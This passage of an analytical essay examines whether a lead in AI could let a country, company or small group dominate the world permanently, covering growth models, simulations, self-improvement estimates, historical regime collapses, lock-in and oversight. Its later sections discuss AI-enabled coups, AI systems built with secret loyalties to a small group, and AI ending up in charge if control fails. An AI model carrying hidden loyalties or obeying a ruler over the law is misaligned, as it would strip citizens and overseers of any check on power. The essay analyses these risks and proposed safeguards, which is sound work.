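Davidson takes diffusion more seriously than the other objections. Followers can copy discoveries that took the leader years of research, and Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States while doing so.

He expects AI to spread even if the leading country has a large advantage, because AI is most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, and most of those are in other countries. For example, American AI might show German workers how to build robots in German factories. If several American companies competed to supply the AI, the German firms might keep most of the profit. The robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany.

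The American government could ban such sales, but they would be very profitable. An American company that sells a robot to a German firm earns the price of the robot and has little reason to care that other German firms will learn from it, even though this shrinks America's lead. Britain's bans on exporting machinery failed partly because individual Britons had the same incentive to sell. A ban on selling AI abroad would also make Americans poorer in the short run and might send customers to Chinese competitors.

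How well followers can copy depends on the AI they have. If German engineers had AI nearly as good as America's, AI would speed up their copying as well as American invention. If only America had such AI, engineers elsewhere might spend months taking apart products that would be obsolete by the time they understood them.

Another objection is that outgrowing the world would set a dangerous precedent. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doesn't think the fear of being left behind later would reliably protect the world. A shared ideology might hold a bloc together, its members might find a way to commit to staying together, and a single country's government could stop part of its own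 economy from breaking away.

He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks an American-led alliance might make that effort against authoritarian countries, and that the existing controls on AI chips would be a start. A small group that had seized power might also try to block diffusion, using obedient AI to run the government and stop unwelcome trades. He is unsure whether diffusion would keep the leader below 90% of world output.

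### Space, and a single company

A country that outgrew everyone else might still lose its lead, because technology presumably has limits and followers could catch up once the leader reached them. Davidson argues that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the energy available in the solar system, and followers who later matched its technology would still have only the remaining tenth.

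He leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of these resources. Other countries would have good reason to stop it, and he deliberately leaves military intervention out of the essay. But the claim about permanence requires only that property claimed during the lead remain secure afterwards, as Spain's land and offices in America did for three centuries, even if the leader takes no more than its share.

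Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, which he finds unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It would then have to acquire more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else combined before rivals caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company began with $1 trillion and had nine months, its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. He estimated that capital would double only about once a year soon after the arrival of AGI, so the company would reach about $1.7 trillion. In a later note he called success more plausible than he had thought, because the race to build capital might begin after an intelligence explosion, when the company's AI would be much better. A government would probably notice a company building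 an industrial base of that size and intervene.

### Three gaps that can feed one another

Davidson's argument starts from the size of whole economies, while Sytsma examines the separate parts of an AI lead and works out when they reinforce one another. The RAND report uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that widens by itself until no policy of the follower's can close it. This depends on whether the gap is growing, so a country can have the advantage while its lead is still small, and a large outside shock could still end it.

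The model has two groups of countries, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

- **Technology:** how good their AI is.
- **Deployment:** how much useful work AI does across their economies.
- **Hardware:** how much AI their chips, data centres and power supplies can run.

Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. A gap of zero means they are equal, and a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. Each further 0.69 doubles the ratio.

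While hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has faded, two equations describe the race:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \lambda_x x + \beta z \qquad\qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \rho x + \lambda_z z$$

Here $x$ is the technology gap and $z$ is the deployment gap. The two $\lambda$ terms describe how each gap would change on its own, and a negative value means the gap would shrink as the follower caught up. $\beta$ measures how much the leader's technology improves when it uses AI more widely, since use provides data and experience. $\rho$ measures the extent to which better technology leads to wider use.

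Suppose both $\lambda$ values are negative. The technology gap grows only if the benefit from wider use outweighs catch-up, which requires $z/x$ to be greater than $-\lambda_x/\beta$. The deployment gap grows only if $z/x$ is less than $-\rho/\lambda_z$. Both gaps can grow together only if there is room between these two limits, which means that

$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

The left side is the strength of the loop between technology and deployment, and the right side is the strength of catch-up.

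For example, if both $\lambda$ values are −0.2, catch-up alone would halve each gap in about three and a half years, and the right side is 0.04. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the gaps close. If both are 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the gaps grow. If the technology and deployment gaps start out equal, they halve about every seven years in the first case and double about every seven years in the second.

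Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, so doubling the gap squares the ratio. The table shows how many times better the leader's technology would be if it started twice as good as the other side's.

| Years | Weak feedback (0.1) | Strong feedback (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 14 | 1.2 | 16 |
| 21 | 1.1 | 256 |

In the second case, the leader pulls away even though the follower steadily copies it. An intelligence explosion would make this easier. In the model, it corresponds to a positive $\lambda_x$, meaning that better AI helps the leader improve AI faster than the follower can copy it. The technology gap then widens even if the leader learns nothing from wider use.

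### The hardware-reinvestment loop

A country that wanted to use AI this widely would soon run short of chips or electricity. It learns only from the AI it can run, so the shortage slows it down. But its higher income lets it buy more hardware than the follower can. It can then run more AI, learn more from using it, improve its technology and earn an even higher income.

If investment responds quickly to income, and the hardware gap would otherwise close, this loop makes the lead grow when

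$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is how strongly the income gap adds to the hardware gap, and $\lambda_h$ is the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself. Suppose again that $\beta$ is 0.3 and both $\lambda$ values are −0.2. If $\mu$ is 0.05, the left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.03, so the lead shrinks. If $\mu$ is 0.1, the left side is 0.03 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead grows.

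Sytsma treats a $\mu$ of 0.1 as equivalent to spending about 10% of national output on AI infrastructure each year, a wartime level of effort. Even then, the gap in this example would eventually double only about every 23 years. A country could spend this much and meet the formal condition for a decisive economic advantage, yet widen its lead very little within a decade.

### What the simulations found

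Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so Sytsma drew 4,000 sets of values at random from wide ranges, gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months, and simulated each race for 20 years.

| Result after 20 years | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The two sides were converging | 21% |
| The lead was self-reinforcing, but the income gap stayed below 100-fold | 28% |
| The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's | 51% |

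A longer head start made extreme gaps more common. When investment responded quickly, 46% of runs with a three-month head start reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 62% of runs with a two-year head start. But the share that converged stayed at 20 to 24% regardless of the head start. In this model, whether a lead grows depends on the strength of the feedback, and the length of the head start affects only how large the lead becomes within 20 years.

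Self-reinforcing technology (a positive $\lambda_x$) accounted for 1,942 (96%) of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Those runs took about ten years on average to reach it. The hardware-reinvestment loop accounted for another 80, which took longer, and the loop between technology and deployment accounted for the remaining two.

These shares are not probabilities. Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5. About five-eighths of that range is positive, so roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 races started from the assumption that the leader's technology would pull away by itself. Among the other 1,500 or so, only about 5% reached a 100-fold gap and more than half converged. For someone who doubts that AI progress is self-reinforcing, the simulations are therefore evidence that extreme dominance is unlikely.

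The upper limit of 0.5 also rests on guesses. Sytsma started from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress about four times as fast. Sytsma then assumed that half of this progress matters for the quality of technology and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after followers have copied what they can. If only a tenth remained, the limit would be about 0.2, and less than half of the range would be positive. The conversion is also loose, because the estimate is a fixed difference between the leader's and follower's growth rates, but $\lambda_x$ multiplies the existing gap, so the difference keeps growing in the simulations.

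The ranges for $\beta$ and $\rho$ also make a growing lead more likely. Sytsma let both run from 0 to 1 because no evidence exists to narrow them. At the middle of their ranges their product is 0.25, while the product of two negative $\lambda$ values is at most 0.108. With plentiful hardware, the lead would therefore grow in a typical draw, and limits on hardware are the main thing holding it back.

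A self-reinforcing lead can also stay small for a long time. In the 28% of runs where the lead was self-reinforcing but didn't reach a 100-fold gap, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years. Such a gap might matter eventually, but a war, a change of government or a new technology could easily intervene first.

In the model, the follower also closes the same fraction of the gap each year, whether it is slightly behind or a hundred times poorer. In reality, that fraction might rise as the gap grows, because a follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to try. Sytsma acknowledges that fewer leads would then widen, and those that did would level off at some very large size. Catch-up could also weaken as the gap grows, because a country can fall so far behind that it lacks the engineers and factories to use what it copies.

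The model has no trade in goods between the two sides, so it leaves out Davidson's German factories, his main reason to expect diffusion. It also leaves out alliances, sabotage and war, and assumes that AI can replace people in every job and stays under its owners' control. Sytsma shows that a lead could still reinforce itself if some jobs needed people, though extra AI would add less to output while its use was limited.

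Finally, a large income gap does not give the richer side control of the poorer one. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't dictate to Russia because Russia could destroy American cities. Sytsma does not claim that a decisive economic advantage would let a country compel others.

### How much a follower could do about it

Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could use to try to stop the leader once the leader's income was five times its own. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to computing hardware and the supplies it needs to build more. Ecosystem containment keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchasing. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

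| Policy and strength | Technology gap self-reinforcing | Technology gap not self-reinforcing |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works much better against a lead that depends on accumulating hardware, because it interrupts the feedback loop at several points. Against self-reinforcing technology, when strong denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by only a little over a year on average. Acting earlier helped, and strong denial prevented a 100-fold gap in about a quarter of these cases if the follower began while the gap was still small.

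The contrast partly reflects the settings. Medium denial lowers $\lambda_x$ by 0.04 and strong denial by 0.06, while $\lambda_x$ can be as high as 0.5, so most self-reinforcing leads remained self-reinforcing whatever the follower did. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would have looked better. The high success rates in the other column come from only about 80 runs.

It is also unclear how a follower could carry out full-stack denial. The follower would need to control chips or other supplies that the leader couldn't replace, but a country that is far ahead in AI will often control those itself. The United States and its allies now use chip controls against China, which is behind them, so the controls help preserve a lead. China's hold on rare earths is closer to what Sytsma has in mind. A follower that controls such a supply would do better to cut it off early, before the leader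 is rich enough to build a substitute.

### Is AI progress self-reinforcing yet?

In both models, domination is more likely if AI speeds up its own development. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine whether this effect is strong enough to cause what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would speed up even if developers added no more researchers or chips.

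AI that helps with research is not enough. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The acceleration sustains itself only if the gain from each trip round this loop is larger than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a product of three quantities:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of AI capability on research} \times \text{effect of algorithms on AI capability} > 1$$

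They estimate the first at about 1, because algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year while the resources used in research have also roughly tripled. They put the third at about 6.5, using Epoch AI's capability index. The second must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

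To estimate the actual figure, they compared Opus 4.8 with a Claude model from February 2025, when AI had no clearly positive effect on programmers' productivity. The newer model scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity in 2026, which works out to 9% a point. At 15% a point, the staff would have been more than nine times as productive. The reported gain is probably too high, so this calculation suggests that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

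The margin is too small to be reassuring. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably been growing. If productivity had doubled over the last four of those 16 points, for example, the recent figure would be about 19%, which is above the threshold.

The threshold could also be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, which counts improvements at every stage of training, that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. Using that figure and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% exceeds. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research resources are growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

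Other evidence is just as mixed. In tests at Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But researchers may run short of compute to test new ideas, and AI may quickly use up the easy improvements to any one algorithm. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that AI able to design and build its successor without people was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

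An acceleration might also be confined to certain skills. AI learns fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, and improving an algorithm is often one of those tasks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI will more likely speed up in these areas first, while progress on messier work remains slow. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability had clearly accelerated, apparently starting with the release of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that this might not extend beyond programming and mathematics. A country that led only in those fields would have great advantages in software and hacking, but its factories, on which Davidson's argument depends, might not grow any faster.

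AI progress could be rapid even without a self-sustaining acceleration, because developers keep adding chips. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total thinking is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. They expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade once AI's contribution rivals the human one. At that pace, a steady lag of several months would be a much larger gap in capability than it is now.

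A self-sustaining acceleration doesn't guarantee that $\lambda_x$ is positive either. The condition in Cunningham and colleagues' paper is about how fast AI improves, while $\lambda_x$ is about the gap that remains after followers have copied the leader. Followers with similar AI and enough compute would speed up too, so they are more likely to fall behind if the leader keeps its best models private.

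The loop from AI to income to hardware is still weak for whole countries. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The loop is stronger for AI companies, since a better model attracts customers and investors who pay for more chips. But much of that money comes from investors who expect future revenue, so the loop could break if they lost confidence, even while the models kept improving.

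## What ended past regimes, and whether AI could prevent it

Whoever gained power through a large lead in AI would still have to keep that power. Past rulers have lost power to their own generals, popular uprisings, old age, economic decline and foreign armies. Anyone who expects AI to make power permanent has to explain why these dangers would go away.

The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted 316 authoritarian leaders who held office between 1946 and 2008 and lost it other than through natural death or a constitutional process such as an election. He could establish what happened to 303 of them.

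| What removed the leader | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders, meaning people from the dictator's inner circle, the government or the security forces, were also the main danger to dictators who had lasted at least a year. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, an academic draft, cites another dataset in which coups account for more than half of about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015.

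These figures describe leaders, and a regime can outlive its leader. After Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, the Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union for another 27 years. Svolik's count also leaves out dictators who died in office, so it doesn't show how many kept power for life.

### Soldiers and officials

A dictator needs allies, such as generals and party leaders, and no court can enforce the bargain between them. The allies' only real protection is the threat of a coup. But a coup may fail, so they sometimes let the dictator take a little more power than agreed. A dictator who does this several times without being overthrown can become too strong to remove, as Stalin did through his purges. Svolik expects such "established autocrats" to be rare. They usually fall for reasons unrelated to their allies. A foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, a popular uprising overthrew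 Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could put many more leaders in Stalin's position. Like Stead and Hobbs, they expect loyal AI to replace the senior officials who could turn on a ruler, but they extend the argument to ordinary soldiers, civil servants and workers. If AI systems did all these jobs and obeyed one person, nobody would be left who could refuse an order. The paper describes two further dangers:

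- **Secret loyalties.** The leaders of an AI project could build systems that appear to serve the law but really work for a small group. Later systems could inherit the same loyalty if these ones helped to design them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or company leaders could be the only people with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion and hacking. Developers already restrict some models to chosen partners, though those models fall well short of what the paper has in mind.

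No ruler has yet replaced an army or a civil service with AI, so the case rests on reasoning about what such systems could do. It is weakest on the changeover, because until AI has replaced them, soldiers and officials still have their power and every reason to object to losing it. Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but think competition could rush them into using such weapons without adequate safeguards.

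The AI would also have to obey the dictator. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, acknowledge that people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other people. They suspect that researchers could solve this problem with enough time and effort. If nobody does, they expect that AI systems could end up in charge instead.

### Popular revolt

In December 1989, after nearly a decade of severe shortages, riots broke out in the Romanian town of Timişoara. The dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn them, but the crowd of about 100,000 demanded that he resign. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to disperse the protesters. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force. Within three days Ceauşescu was a prisoner, and after a summary trial soldiers shot him and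 his wife.

The crowd began the revolution, but it might well have failed if the army had kept obeying orders. For *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They attribute part of the difference to the ability of large peaceful movements to win over soldiers and officials.

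A regime that replaced its soldiers with obedient AI would therefore have less to fear from both crowds and coups. Davidson and colleagues add that strikes would lose their leverage if AI could do the strikers' work, and that AI would make surveillance and censorship far more effective. Unarmed people might still defeat a weak state by force of numbers, but Finnveden and colleagues consider that implausible once the power gap between a regime and its population is large enough.

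People could lose this influence without a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and economies have served human interests largely because they needed people to take part. A state that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. That reason would weaken if the state could fund itself by taxing AI profits instead.

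Research on dictatorships gives this argument some support. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) argues that leaders liberalise when the public is the greater threat to them, and concentrate power when insiders are. If so, a ruler with nothing to fear from the public would lose one of the main reasons to grant it rights.

Citizens of a democracy could still vote to tax AI companies or reserve some decisions for people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would spend part of their growing wealth on influencing politics and public opinion, which would make such measures harder to pass and the companies richer still. This feedback loop is plausible, but the paper's argument depends on AI outcompeting people in almost every role. If a state still needed many of its people, it would have to bargain with them.

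### A ruler's death

The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god except Aten, the sun disc, and built monuments with names meaning that they would last forever. After his death, Egyptians gradually returned to their old religion and demolished many of the monuments.

Finnveden and colleagues cite evidence on how much a ruler's death usually matters. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

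Both could be right, because most dictators lose power before they die of old age. Suppose a dictator has an 8% chance each year of being overthrown and a 2% chance of dying. If those risks stay constant, the average reign lasts ten years. Medicine that removed the risk of death would extend the average to twelve and a half years. AI that removed the risk of overthrow would extend it to fifty, and removing both risks would leave nothing to end the reign. Longer life would therefore extend a reign far more if AI already protected the dictator from coups and revolts.

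Akhenaten's deeper problem was that his successors did not share his goals. *AGI and Lock-in* explains how AI might solve this even if rulers still died, and what it would take to lock in a set of goals. A state of affairs is locked in when it becomes very hard to change for a very long time.

The founders of a regime would first need a full record of what they wanted. A written constitution does not cover situations they never considered. An AI system could question the founders at length about difficult cases, and later judge new situations as they would have.

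The regime would then have to protect this record from damage. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the regime keeps three copies and goes with the majority, the chance of error falls to about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, it falls to about 1 in 100,000. These figures hold only if the errors are independent, so the regime would keep its copies far enough apart that a single fire or earthquake could not destroy them all.

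It is harder to stop the AI's goals from changing as it learns. A person's values can shift with experience, and an AI system's might too. For important decisions, the regime could start up an unchanged copy of the original system, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for its judgment. It could also give many copies slightly different information and take a majority vote. It could often reset AI systems doing routine work to an earlier, well-tested state. As a last resort, the regime could forbid any thinking that might change its values, including philosophy.

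Finnveden and colleagues think the argument about storing information is solid. They are less certain that AI systems would adopt the intended goals and keep them, though they think a regime could probably achieve this. They note that the AI would need only about human-level ability, and that a regime without competitors could use slow and expensive checks.

A regime could achieve this in stages, first securing enough stability to last a few decades and then using that time to work out how to last for centuries. The same methods could protect things many people value, such as elections or basic rights. The paper is about what is feasible and does not claim that anyone is likely to do it.

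### Stagnation and decay

States may become more fragile with age even when they manage each succession. Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University and colleagues used methods from the study of human lifespans to analyse how long 324 pre-modern states survived. They found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off, whereas an earlier study of 42 empires had found that age made no difference. In people, the risk of death keeps doubling every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives much past 100 (Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023)). Old states have no such limit because their risk stops rising, and Venice's hereditary regime lasted 500 years.

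A second database gave similar results, but Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) describes weaknesses in both. The end of a state can mean anything from a new ruling elite to the loss of government, writing and much of the population. Dates are also open to dispute. Crusaders partitioned Constantinople in 1204 and the Ottomans conquered it in 1453, and either year could count as the end of the Byzantine Empire. The researchers used a range of dates to allow for this.

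The study also doesn't establish why the risk rises as states age. Scheffer's team suggests growing inequality, conflict within the elite, environmental damage and institutions that take too much from the population as possible causes. AI might help a government manage its water or farmland better, but it could equally help an elite take more from the population. Until researchers know which cause matters most, they can't say much from this finding about whether AI would stop the risk from rising.

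The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, proposes a more specific cause of decline. He argues that centralised systems can be good at refining what they already know how to do, but are bad at exploring when nobody knows what will work. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and put the first person into space, but missed the computer revolution. Its planners controlled innovation at Zelenograd, the Soviet centre for electronics, while companies in Silicon Valley competed and tried many ideas. Frey draws on Friedrich Hayek's argument that planners lack the local knowledge held by people across an economy.

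He finds milder versions of the problem in Japan and western Europe. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of Japanese research spending went on improving processes. This focus on processes helped much less once innovation centred on software. In today's China, Frey says, the government favours politically reliable firms when it hands out licences, credit and contracts, while the most innovative firms, such as DeepSeek, tend to lack strong connections.

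AI might weaken this cause of decline by doing the exploring itself. A central planner could use AI to gather far more local knowledge and run thousands of experiments at once. Frey doubts that language models would find anything truly new, because they learn from what people have already written. He points out that a model trained in 1633 would have repeated the view that the sun goes round the earth. He also cites the models' score of about 5% on a test of reasoning, but that score is out of date. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, Claude agents found a better method than two human researchers did, so AI can already do some exploring once people have chosen the problem.

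This progress weakens Frey's point about ability more than his point about control. A ruler who owned all the AI would decide which questions it could investigate, and might forbid any research that could produce a rival. Such a regime would probably discover less than a free society with the same technology, but that might not bring it down. Finnveden and colleagues note that a regime without competitors could choose to stop technological progress altogether, which would make its values easier to preserve.

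### Outside rivals

Stagnation was dangerous for the Soviet Union because other countries did not stagnate. Caplan argues that party members lost faith in their system when they saw that people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. Japan gave up guns almost completely during its long isolation, and this was safe until an American fleet arrived in 1853.

Foreign intervention removed only 5% of the leaders in Svolik's table, but his data begin after the Second World War, which ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Earlier, Napoleon's armies ended the Venetian regime and set off the collapse of Spain's American empire.

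AI could remove this danger only if it left the regime without serious rivals. *AGI and Lock-in* considers a case where most of the world's military and economic powers agree to set up an AI-run institution and give it the means to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues believe the institution could then pursue its goals for at least millions of years. It could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered those of its opponents, which would make surveillance cheap. It would need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a competing power, or settling in space beyond its reach.

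That conclusion assumes that the regime starts with uncontested dominance, close to what Bostrom meant by a decisive strategic advantage. A dictator who used AI to prevent coups and revolts in one country would not have that dominance, and could still lose a war or fall behind freer neighbours. But a regime can be safe from invasion without dominating the world. Nuclear weapons already help protect North Korea, one of the world's poorest dictatorships, from invasion, and AI might also protect such a regime from its own people.

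### How likely is control by a few people?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a November post linked to the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future.

The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would get about 12% by the same reasoning, plus whatever risk remains if either one fails.

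Heads of government account for most of the 23%. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and the head of a democratic government joining forces with a leading AI company. The autocratic route doesn't require overthrowing a democracy, and almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, according to 80,000 Hours.

Routes that rely on the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8%. The company would have to get past its own government, which could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

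These numbers are personal judgments with wide ranges. By the author's account, they combine "gut estimates" with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Splitting a question into smaller parts can expose a mistake in the reasoning, but the results are still guesses. No past case meets the two conditions, so nobody can check the 23% against a historical record, as Svolik could with beliefs about popular uprisings. The ranking of the routes is more useful, because readers can examine the reasons for it without accepting the figures.

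### Governments, competing developers and oversight

The low figure for company leaders depends on governments being willing to act. They have the power, as the United States showed when it restricted access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, but their willingness is less certain. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) criticises the commitment that AI executives signed at the White House that September. The commitment left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties.

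Governments also offer no protection when the head of government is the problem. A president working with an AI company would have little reason to stop the company from becoming too powerful.

A takeover could be harder if several developers had similarly advanced AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's model could not compromise all of those systems. Cotra notes that the leading companies are close enough in ability for this today, but she doubts they would stay close if AI greatly accelerated AI research.

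AI Futures' *AI 2040* proposes that governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. This would prevent a monopoly for as long as the agreement held, but it requires the countries and companies that are ahead to give up their lead. Competition between companies would also help less against a government that could give orders to all of them.

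AI can also strengthen oversight. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' past statements, which now takes time and expertise. He also describes a bad outcome in which the state uses the technology to watch everyone, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Both could happen together, since a government might let people check its statistics while monitoring anyone who tried to organise against it.

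Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that societies can draw on centuries of thinking about checks and balances. She likes the idea of giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems, so that a legislature or court would not have to rely on what the executive chose to tell it.

Better information would help a court discover that a president had broken the law, but the court would still need someone to carry out its ruling. Today police officers, soldiers and officials do that work, and they can refuse an illegal order. If AI systems replace them, the court's power will depend on whether those systems obey the law or the president. Davidson and colleagues therefore want governments to set rules for the legitimate use of AI, and developers to build those rules into their systems and audit the systems for secret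 loyalties. These safeguards would be much easier to introduce while governments still depend on people who can insist on them.
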